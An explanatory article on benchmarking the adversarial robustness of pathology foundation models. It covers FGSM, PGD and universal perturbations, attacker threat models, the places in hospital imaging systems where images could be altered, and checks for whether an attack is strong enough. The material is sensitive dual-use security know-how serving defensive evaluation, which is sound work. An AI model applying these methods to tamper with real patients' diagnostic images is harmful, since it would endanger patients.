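# How to Benchmark the Adversarial Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models

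## Pathology foundation models and adversarial examples

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue on glass slides. A stain, usually haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei purple and the material around them pink. Scanners now turn many of these slides into digital images, and software can search the images for tumours, classify tumours by subtype or predict their mutations. Older software used a separate neural network for each task, each trained on its own expert-labelled images. A foundation model is one large network that learns general features of tissue from a huge, mostly unlabelled collection of images, and many diagnostic tools can then use those features. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) dates the rapid growth of such models to 2023.

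An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. If many tools use the same network, one such change can cause errors in all of them.

### From glass slide to prediction

A whole-slide image, the scan of an entire slide, is too large for a neural network to process in one pass. It typically measures about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to GENCI, the French national computing body. Software therefore discards the blank glass and cuts the tissue into small squares called tiles (many papers call them patches), usually 224, 256 or 512 pixels wide. For the largest slide in EBRAINS, a public collection, *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) reports 31,469 tiles at 256 pixels or 7,964 at 512 pixels.

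The encoder, which is the foundation model itself, processes each tile separately and returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the tile in all later steps. UNI2-h, a widely used encoder, takes a tile of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, and returns an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Tiles that show similar tissue tend to get similar embeddings, so a simple classifier can often make the final prediction from them.

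To predict whether a single tile contains tumour, for example, developers train a head, a small classifier that maps embeddings to labels. A linear head, or linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. Predictions about the whole slide, such as the subtype of a cancer, also require an aggregator, which combines thousands of tile embeddings into one slide embedding that a head turns into a prediction. A common aggregator, attention-based multiple-instance learning, learns how much weight to give each tile and needs only slide-level labels.

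The models that appear repeatedly in robustness tests sit at different points in this chain. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues and the developers' documentation.

| Model | Kind | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Tile encoder, 681 million parameters | Over 200 million tiles from Mass General Brigham |
| Virchow2 | Tile encoder, 632 million parameters | 3.1 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, at four magnifications |
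| H-optimus-1 (successor to H-optimus-0) | Tile encoder, 1.1 billion parameters | Billions of tiles from over 1 million slides |
| Prov-GigaPath | Tile encoder of 1.1 billion parameters plus a slide encoder | 1.3 billion tiles from 171,189 slides |
| CONCH | Tile-level model of images and text | 1.17 million image–caption pairs |
| TITAN | Slide-level model of images and text | 335,645 slides, with captions and reports for many |

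Prov-GigaPath and TITAN come with a pretrained aggregator, or slide encoder. Prov-GigaPath's must handle very long inputs. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports slides with as many as 70,121 tiles. For TITAN, a companion model called CONCHv1.5 encodes each 512-pixel tile as 768 numbers, and the slide encoder reads these embeddings as a grid that preserves the layout of the tissue, as *Integrating Radiomics and Computational Pathology to Predict Early Recurrence* describes in an application to pancreatic cancer. CONCH and TITAN also learned from text, so they can classify an image without a trained head by matching it to a written description.

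All six use vision transformers, networks that divide an image into a grid of small squares and learn which squares are relevant to one another.

### Why a shared encoder is a shared weakness

Developers commonly freeze the encoder and train only the head. Mahmood Lab's *Model Card for UNI* lists tile classification, image retrieval and slide classification among the uses that need no further training of UNI2-h. If *f* is the encoder and *h* is the head, the prediction for a tile *x* is *h*(*f*(*x*)). The head receives only the embedding *f*(*x*), so an attacker who finds a small change δ that moves *f*(*x* + δ) far from *f*(*x*) corrupts the input of every head trained on *f*, without needing to know what those heads do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, call such weaknesses "centralized vulnerabilities".

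Pathology foundation models are widely reused, at least in research. The UNI2-h page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 168,209 downloads in one month, and Bioptimus, the company behind the H-optimus models, reports more than one million downloads of H-optimus-0. Downloads are a poor measure of clinical use, because one laboratory can download the same file many times and the UNI2-h licence forbids commercial use. However, they do show how easily an attacker could obtain the weights.

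Heads that share a foundation model may not be equally vulnerable to the same attack. If a linear head multiplies the embedding by weights *w*, the attack changes its score by *w* · (*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*)), which is zero when the embedding moves at right angles to *w*. The same altered tile may therefore flip a tumour detector's prediction but leave a mutation predictor's unchanged, so testing one head provides little evidence about the robustness of another.

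### How attackers compute the change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found that a hardly perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The usual formal definition limits the change to a budget ε. A digital image normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and ε is the most by which the attacker may raise or lower any of these values. An adversarial example is then an image *x* + δ, with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction, that the model gets wrong although it gets *x* right.

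Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which finds such an image in one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. *L* is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the image increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 or −1. FGSM therefore shifts every colour value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

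A made-up linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each of a tile's *n* = 150,528 colour values by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "tumour" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.0001 or −0.0001, and the clean tile scores +10, which corresponds to a 99.995% probability of tumour in a logistic classifier. The attacker lowers each value with a positive weight by one level and raises each value with a negative weight by one level. Each change is too small to see and takes only 0.0001 off the score, but together the 150,528 changes subtract 15.05. The score drops to −5.05 and the probability of tumour to about 0.6%.

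Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of one-level changes in random directions largely cancel. The score typically moves by about 0.04 (the weight times the square root of *n*). In general, the aligned change moves the score by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, so the damage grows with the number of pixels while the visible change stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although the changes were plainly visible, at up to a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel.

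They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models, but that explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks' outputs along the line from an image to its FGSM counterpart and found that they bend more often there than along a line in a random direction. The toy example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why a particular deep network fails.

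The bends also give a practical reason to take more than one step, since a gradient measured at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures it afresh each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

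The image after *t* steps is *xᵗ*, and α is the step size, normally smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the nearest permitted level. With ε = 4 and α = 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 can move one level per step but stays between 116 and 124. FGSM amounts to a single step of size ε. PGD often starts from a random point inside the permitted range, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and reached very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

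An attacker can use either formula on the encoder alone, with no diagnosis to target, by replacing *L* with a measure of how far the embedding has moved from that of the clean image.

Both formulas need the gradient, and hence the model's weights. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can compute the change on another model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation that fooled one network could also fool a second network trained on different data. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy on small photographs under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks.

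### The first tests in pathology

In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) proposed adversarial testing as a routine check on pathology models, alongside accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network (which slides small filters across an image), to detect tumour cells in 224-pixel tiles of breast tissue. They had 1,157 tiles with five or more tumour cells and 878 with none. The model looked sound by the usual standards. Its mean accuracy was 89%, and maps of the pixels that most influenced its predictions highlighted tumour cells.

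PGD flipped the model's answer on every tile they attacked, even when they capped the change at half a level, the smallest that rounding can turn into a different pixel value. They also used the tumour tiles in the training set to compute a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern for all images. When they added it to 376 new tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly, the model missed the tumour in 319 (84.8%). To check that the tissue still looked the same, they showed a pathologist 20 tumour tiles in original and altered form, with two copies of each. The pathologist recognised tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals across the two copies, and in 18 of the altered tiles both times. The trial was small, with one reader and 20 tiles, but it gave no sign that the attacks changed what an expert would see.

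Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, asked whether the type of network matters. They trained a convolutional ResNet50 and a vision transformer to tell three subtypes of kidney cancer apart, using slides from 897 patients, and tested both on 249 patients from Aachen. Each 512-pixel tile inherited the label of its slide, and averaging the tile predictions gave the result for the slide. Their score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. PGD separated two models that had looked equal:

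| Attack strength (ε) | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On a second task, gastric cancer subtyping, the convolutional network's score fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the highest of these attack strengths. Training on attacked images restored much of the lost performance, but the transformer stayed usable without it. After this training, the ResNet50 scored 0.932 on kidney cancer at ε = 0.0015. A larger convolutional network with more pretraining data did little better than the ResNet50, which suggests that neither size nor data explains the transformer's robustness. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology products should be built on vision transformers.

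If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in such code, ε = 0.0015 is 0.38 of one level on the 0–255 scale, and saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. The same study also tested ε = 0.1, close to the point where its one human observer began to notice the noise, and the transformer's lead nearly disappeared at that budget. PGD succeeded on 64.0% of tiles against the ResNet50 and 60.9% against the transformer. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, succeeded slightly more often against the transformer (55.8%) than against the ResNet50 (54.9%). The study established that the transformer has an advantage at extremely small budgets, which is a much narrower claim than inherent robustness.

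Pathology moved to transformers mostly for other reasons. When Wang and colleagues attacked seven transformer-based foundation models with a budget of 20 levels, accuracy fell substantially on all of them.

### What a comparison has to hold constant

The two early studies don't show whether the ResNet-18 is more fragile than the ResNet50, because their results aren't comparable. One counted the breast tissue tiles whose predicted class changed under attack, the other ranked kidney patients, and they used different attack budgets. Benchmark designers have to fix the data, metric and attack budget before they test any models.

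A benchmark should first specify the attacker's access to the model, because the same hardened network scored 46% or 64% depending on that access. It should then specify the attack, including the number of steps, the step size and the restarts, because a model can look more robust than it is if the search for an adversarial image stops early.

The budget ε needs a unit as well as a number. Before an image reaches the encoder, software normalises it by subtracting a constant from each colour value and dividing by another, and these constants vary by model. Under the published settings of UNI2-h and those in Bioptimus' *Model card for H-optimus-1*, a change of 0.1 after normalisation equals 5.7 levels of blue for UNI2-h and 4.5 for H-optimus-1. A benchmark that sets ε after normalisation therefore lets an attacker change the blue values about a quarter more for UNI2-h. Larger tiles can also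 give the attacker an advantage. A 512-pixel tile holds over five times as many values as a 224-pixel one, so in the linear example, with weights of the same size, the same ε would move the score about five times as far.

Every encoder needs a head trained with the same recipe on the same labelled clean tiles. Otherwise, differences between the heads will affect the comparison. Encoders also differ in clean accuracy, so the benchmark must report it alongside accuracy under attack. For example, if two models both fall to 60%, one that started at 97% has lost more than a third of its correct answers, while one that started at 80% has lost a quarter.

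## Which attacker the benchmark should assume

The same noise method can leave UNI2-h with almost all of its accuracy or none of it, depending on whether the attacker had the patient's image in advance. A benchmark therefore has to describe its attacker before it reports a number. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by their goals, what they can alter and what they know. Here the attacker alters only the images that a finished model receives. The benchmark must still specify the attacker's goal, access to the model and knowledge of the patient.

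### Access, knowledge and aim

An attacker who has the encoder, the aggregator and the head can compute how each pixel affects the diagnosis, while one who has only the encoder can compute only how each pixel affects the embedding. An attacker with none of these parts can try a transfer attack, or can send altered images to the tool and learn from its outputs. NIST reports that recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that figure is for machine-learning classifiers in general, and a single query to a slide-level tool may require encoding thousands of tiles.

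The realistic middle case is an attacker who has the encoder but not the head. Developers publish encoder weights, but a hospital or company trains the head on its own labelled slides and has little reason to release it. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses this attacker in its tests. The attacker knows the encoder and aggregator but not the head's structure, labels or outputs, and moves the slide embedding as far as possible from its original position. NIST calls such partial knowledge "grey-box" and notes that knowledge of the features is an important assumption in fields such as healthcare.

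The assumption that the attacker has the aggregator holds for Prov-GigaPath and TITAN, which come with one. If a developer trains an aggregator in-house, it is as private as the head, and the attacker has to work from tile embeddings. If the developer also retrains the encoder, the public weights are only similar to the target's, and the attack becomes a transfer attack.

Even a distant relationship between the attacker's network and the target can help the attacker. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and images of lymph node tissue. Attacks could transfer much better between networks both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, than between networks trained from scratch, even when the two networks had different architectures.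 Differences in the medical training data weakened the attacks considerably. Tools built on the same frozen foundation model are much more closely related, since their encoders are identical.

Keeping the head private may not offer much protection either. A linear head on a foundation model typically takes less than two seconds to train, so an attacker who can guess the task and find labelled public tiles can train a substitute. How well the substitute works depends on how closely those tiles resemble the private training data.

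The attacker may have an exact copy of the patient's image, know only the diagnosis, or know nothing about the patient. They may want to cause any error, cause a specific error, or damage the features the model extracts. Someone who wants an insurer to pay for cancer treatment needs a false positive, while a saboteur may accept any mistake. When a task has only two answers, each image can be misclassified in only one way, but a benchmark should still count missed tumours and false alarms separately because they harm patients differently.

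### Image-specific, class-specific and universal noise

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 study, compared attackers with different knowledge of the patient. A linear head on UNI2-h sorted tiles of colorectal tissue into nine classes, such as fat, lymphocytes and tumour, with 97.37% accuracy on unperturbed tiles.

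| Noise | Accuracy on the images used to build it | Accuracy on new images | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific: one pattern per tile | 0.00% | 95.00% | The exact tile, its correct label, the encoder and the head |
| Class-specific: one pattern per tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% | Example tiles of the class, the class of the target tile, the encoder and the head |
| Universal: one pattern for every tile | 14.10% | 12.27% | Example tiles of similar tissue and the encoder |

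Image-specific noise greatly reduces accuracy on the tile it was computed for but has little effect on others. The attacker must intercept the file before the diagnostic software reads it, compute the noise (100 steps per tile in this experiment) and replace the file with the altered version. Another image-specific method, which disrupts the features that matter most to the prediction, gave similar results, with 0.8% accuracy on the tiles it targeted and 89.5% on new ones.

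An attacker using class-specific noise has to know each tile's class beforehand. The classes in this experiment are types of tissue, and one slide usually contains several. An earlier biopsy or the patient's record might reveal that the patient has colorectal cancer, but not which tiles show tumour and which show fat. The 29.80% therefore applies to an attacker who can label each tile.

An attacker can use the universal pattern without knowing anything about the patient. Wang and colleagues built it from 900 tiles by pushing their embeddings away from the originals, and it worked as well on unseen tiles as on those 900. It reduced accuracy to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from random guessing among nine classes.

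Wang and colleagues order the three attacks by how much the attacker knows about the patient, but the attacks also differ in their access to the trained head and the correct labels. The image-specific and class-specific attacks used both to push predictions away from the right answer, whereas the universal attack used only the encoder. The gap between 0% and 14.10% therefore combines the advantages of having the tile and having the head. The methods section also states a budget of 20 levels for the universal pattern but none for the other two attacks.

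The attack's aim also affects how to interpret accuracy. An attack that uses the correct label can drive accuracy to zero, because it steers each image away from that label. An attack that scrambles the embedding doesn't push images toward a wrong label, so it may leave accuracy near chance, which is 50% on a balanced two-class task. A score of 50% on such a task doesn't show that the model is half-robust, because the attack could have destroyed all the useful information in the embedding.

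The comparison omits the attacker who matters most for a shared encoder, someone who has the patient's image and the public encoder but not the task-specific head. Optimizing image-specific noise against the embedding alone, with the same 20-level budget, would test this attacker.

### Where someone could alter an image

An attacker needs a place to change the image as well as a way to compute the change. Wang and colleagues list the scanner, the archive, the connections between them, and the web portals hospitals use to send slides out for a second opinion as possible places. Pathology departments can increasingly store slides in the same archives as X-rays and CT scans, using DICOM, the standard format for medical images. *HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community White Papers*, a review of guidance from two health-informatics societies, recommends shared infrastructure partly because departments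 can reuse its security. It also warns that careless configuration can let in both insiders and outsiders.

Radiology offers the best evidence that such access is possible. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) describe a covert test, carried out with a hospital's permission, in which they attached a device to the network beside a working CT scanner, then intercepted and altered its scans. *Medical Device Image*, a briefing from the US health department (HHS), discusses their results and lists scanner workstations and the archive server among the points of attack. Some archives can be reached without a break-in. In a quick search of Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers exposed online. The true number was probably lower, because such counts can include decoy servers that researchers use to study attackers. An exposed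 server also does not necessarily let a stranger replace images. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, the security company Trend Micro found that 44% of such servers fall into groups that run identical software, so a method that works on one may work on many.

Wang and colleagues also describe a physical route, in which someone makes glass slides or coverslips with a faint pattern that the scanner records along with the tissue, but they do not report testing it. The pattern would have to survive the scanner's optics and line up with the tiles that software cuts later. Alignment could also be a problem for an attacker who alters a stored slide image, because the universal pattern fits a 224-pixel tile and partly follows the grid into which the encoder divides that tile.

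These entry points need different protections. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) includes digital signatures among the building blocks of a secure archive. If the scanner signs each file, software can detect a later change of any size, whichever encoder the hospital uses. A signature would not help if the scanner were compromised or the pattern were already on the glass. Rescanning the slide on a clean machine would expose a compromised scanner but not a pattern on the glass.

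### The dispute over realism

Anyone who can replace a slide image could probably do something simpler, such as swapping two patients' files or editing a report. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Researchers often motivate their work with a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. An attacker might not have to change anything. The head on UNI2-h already misreads about one clean tile in 38, so someone who controls which slides reach the software could look for slides that it gets wrong.

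Mirsky and colleagues' experiment supports the objection. They used a generative network to add lung tumours to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. Even after being told about the tampering, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours. The changes also fooled a leading screening model every time. Imperceptible noise leaves the diagnosis visible to any pathologist who looks at the slide, so an attacker who has to deceive both the doctor and the software would do better to alter the tissue shown in the image.

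Bortsova and colleagues argued that noise is the more likely method because convincing edits are hard to make and control, whereas noise within a small budget always looks realistic. That argument is weaker now because image generators have improved greatly since 2020. Their point about fraud has held up better. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) cites an estimate that fraud cost healthcare as much as $272 billion in 2011, and predicts that algorithms will decide insurance claims and measure the outcomes of drug trials. An altered image may be harder to trace than a false billing code if no person reads the slide. An auditor who reads it later will see the true diagnosis, but the attacker can still blame the software.

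There is little evidence of attacks like Mirsky and colleagues' outside research. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) reports no known case, and a search of later incident reports found no confirmed one. The incidents that Hardner (2026) describes at radiology practices in 2025 were data breaches. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since a successful one would look like an ordinary software error. In other fields, though, attackers seem to prefer crude methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing gradients.

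The better argument for these tests is that they measure how fragile the features are, whether or not a criminal ever exploits that fragility. When Wang and colleagues added random noise within the same 20-level limit, accuracy hardly fell. A computed pattern of the same maximum size reduced the encoder to guessing, so a benchmark that used only random noise would have missed the weakness. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it for a related reason. He thinks security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The universal pattern took about 13 minutes to compute on one desktop graphics card, and it also harmed the performance of encoders not used to build it.

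The risk from a fragile encoder also depends on how often someone attacks it. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened image classifier makes up for its lower ordinary accuracy only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The record of hospital incidents does not suggest a rate near that. Robust accuracy can therefore help a hospital choose between encoders that perform equally well on clean slides, but it is a poor reason to accept a noticeably less accurate one.

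### Attackers that need separate scores

A single average over all attackers would hide the differences that matter to a hospital, such as whether an attacker must obtain the patient's file first. Four cases differ enough to need their own scores:

| Score | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Encoder, aggregator, head, patient's image and correct label | Nothing relevant |
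| Encoder access | Encoder, any public aggregator and patient's image | Head and label |
| Universal noise | Encoder and example tiles | Head and patient's image |
| Transfer | A different encoder and patient's image | The target's weights |

Encoder access should carry the most weight in a comparison of foundation models, because it matches how developers use these models and the attack does not depend on one task's head. Full access gives the worst case for a particular diagnostic tool. It also lets us check the benchmark, because an attacker with full access can do everything that one with less access can. If accuracy is higher under full access, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion", the full-access attack has missed adversarial images that the weaker attack found. This check works only if both attacks use the same images and budget.

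Transfer attacks need a separate score because some developers keep their encoders private, and the result depends on which other encoder the attacker starts from. Class-specific noise can remain optional because the attacker must know a lot about each tile. Query attacks depend on what a finished product outputs, so they belong in tests of that product. The benchmark should leave out patterned glass until someone shows that a scanner can record the pattern faithfully enough to mislead an encoder.

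## How to tell whether an attack is strong enough

The accuracy a model keeps under an attack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower the measured accuracy. If an attack finds an image that the model gets wrong, anyone can confirm the weakness by running the model on that image. But a failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists within the budget, because the search may have missed it.

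Published figures for robust accuracy have often been much too high. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested 49 networks that their developers had hardened against attack. They measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the networks, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13. In the worst case, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences that their developers had already tested with attacks tailored to them.

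A weak attack can also distort a ranking. If the search works badly on one encoder, that encoder will look more robust than the others even if it isn't.

### Loss, step size and number of steps

An attacker with full access usually maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Let *zᵢ* be the head's raw score for class *i*, *pᵢ* the probability it derives from that score, and *y* the correct class. The gradient is then:

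$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the head gives the right answer a probability *p_y* close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and both terms are nearly zero. The computer may round them to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any prediction. On one network that Croce and Hein tested, an attack using cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 81.30% to only 79.67%, while a similar search with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

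A linear head can cause the same problem. When the embeddings separate the classes cleanly and the head is trained with little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its weights keep growing, which makes its predictions more confident. Two laboratories could then report different robust accuracies for the same encoder because they chose different penalties.

A safer loss is the margin, the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. DLR needs at least three classes, and the version that aims at a chosen wrong class needs four. Many pathology tasks have fewer. Of the six tasks that Liu and colleagues use, four have two classes and one has three, so the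 targeted version would work on only one, while the plain margin works on all six.

An attacker without access to the head can instead alter the image to move its embedding as far as possible. *Task Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests this on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and reports that the same altered images cause errors in both classification and segmentation (outlining objects).

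The step size matters as much as the loss. Twenty steps of 0.1 levels can move a pixel by only two levels, half of a four-level budget, while very large steps can jump back and forth across the images with the highest loss. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss or if the highest loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks.

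The best step size can also depend on whether the attack targets the encoder it was built on or a different one. When Wang and colleagues increased the step size used to build their universal pattern on UNI2-h, the damage to UNI2-h kept growing, but the damage to other encoders peaked at an intermediate size. The pattern in their main results uses that intermediate size, so it is probably not the strongest universal attack on UNI2-h.

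The number of steps an attack needs varies between models. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues found that white-box attacks on ordinary photographs generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps when pixel values can change by up to eight levels, but they cite cases that needed a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack finds more errors. This check is especially important for THUNDER, a benchmark of pathology encoders, because its attack uses only five steps.

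The check can be slow on whole slides. One 20-step attack on TITAN took Liu and colleagues about 9.3 hours for the kidney cancer task on a data-centre graphics card, so 1,000 steps would take roughly 19 days. A benchmark can run the longer attack on a random subset of slides. It should also require every encoder to reach the same standard of convergence, since 100 steps may be enough for one encoder but not another.

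Restarts help when an attack's search gets stuck, and Carlini and colleagues cite evidence that at least ten random starting points work well. Changing the target class may help more. In 35 of 36 comparisons on photographs, Croce and Hein found more errors by targeting nine wrong classes in turn than by using five random restarts, though nine runs also take more compute than five.

### Why an embedding attack needs a random start

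For attacks on the embedding, a random starting point is a necessity. Take a clean tile *x*, a change δ and an encoder *f*. The squared distance between the clean and attacked embeddings is:

$$D(\delta) = \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla D(\delta) = 2\,J(x+\delta)^{\top}\,\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)$$

Here *J* is the table of rates at which each number in the embedding changes with each pixel value. At δ = 0 the two embeddings are identical, so the bracket is zero and the gradient is zero for any encoder. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original tile. PGD started from the same point never moves, even with 1,000 steps. Geometrically, the distance is zero at the clean image and can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum, where the slope is zero.

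Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings, has the same flaw. With *u* = *f*(*x*) and *v* = *f*(*x* + δ):

$$S = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \nabla_v S = \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert}\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} - S\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

At the clean image, *v* = *u* and *S* = 1, so the terms in the bracket cancel and the gradient is again zero, because the similarity is at its maximum. Adding an aggregator doesn't help, because the clean and attacked slide embeddings also start out identical.

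Starting the attack from a small random change *r* solves the problem. The embedding then moves by about *Jr*, and the gradient becomes roughly 2*J*ᵀ*Jr*, which favours the pixel changes that affect the embedding most. The direction still depends on *r*, especially for a one-step attack, which has no later steps to correct it. A benchmark should therefore specify how to draw the starting points and how many to use. Alternatively, the attacker can push the embedding in a fixed direction *w*. The gradient of *w* · *f*(*x* + δ) at the clean image is *J*ᵀ*w*, which is generally not zero.

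Rounding errors may also move an attack off the flat point. They can leave a tiny difference between two embeddings that should be identical, and the sign function turns even a minute gradient into a full step. Wang and colleagues describe a universal pattern that starts at all zeros and minimises cosine similarity. Its first gradient should be zero by the derivation above, yet the finished pattern was highly effective. Rounding may explain this, but a benchmark shouldn't rely on it, because the results could then change with the graphics card or the numerical precision.

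### AutoAttack and the inherited checks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers wouldn't have to tune an attack for each new model. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy for 100 steps. The second runs Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again for nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

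Three networks for classifying small photographs show why the variety matters. Mądry and colleagues trained one on attacked images, while Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues each developed one of the others as a defence. The table gives their accuracy (%) under a budget of about eight levels.

| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
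| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The gradient attacks give nearly the same results on Mądry's network, and Square Attack does worse, as expected of a search without gradients. An attack using only the cross-entropy loss would have made Pang's network look almost perfectly robust. Square Attack beats every gradient attack on Xiao's network, which is a sign of gradient masking, where adversarial images still exist but the gradients no longer help find them.

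AutoAttack needs some changes before it can test pathology encoders. A nine-class tissue task has only eight wrong classes to target, and a two-class task needs the margin instead of DLR. FAB and DLR require a classification head, so they can't simulate an attacker who has only the encoder. Auto-PGD and Square Attack can maximise any number computed from the image, including the distance between embeddings, provided Auto-PGD starts from a random point.

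*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) extends AutoAttack with AutoAE, which automatically combines AutoAttack's components. It also describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy beside its accuracy under AutoAttack, because specialised attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack misses. Croce and Hein themselves called AutoAttack a minimum test. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report using AutoAttack on pathology foundation models.

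The checklist by Carlini and colleagues is instead meant to reveal when an attack has gone wrong. Many of its items follow from simple logic. For example, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight levels can also change it by four, so a larger budget should never produce fewer errors. Another item checks for hardness inversion by comparing white-box attacks with attacks that use no gradients. Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every item.

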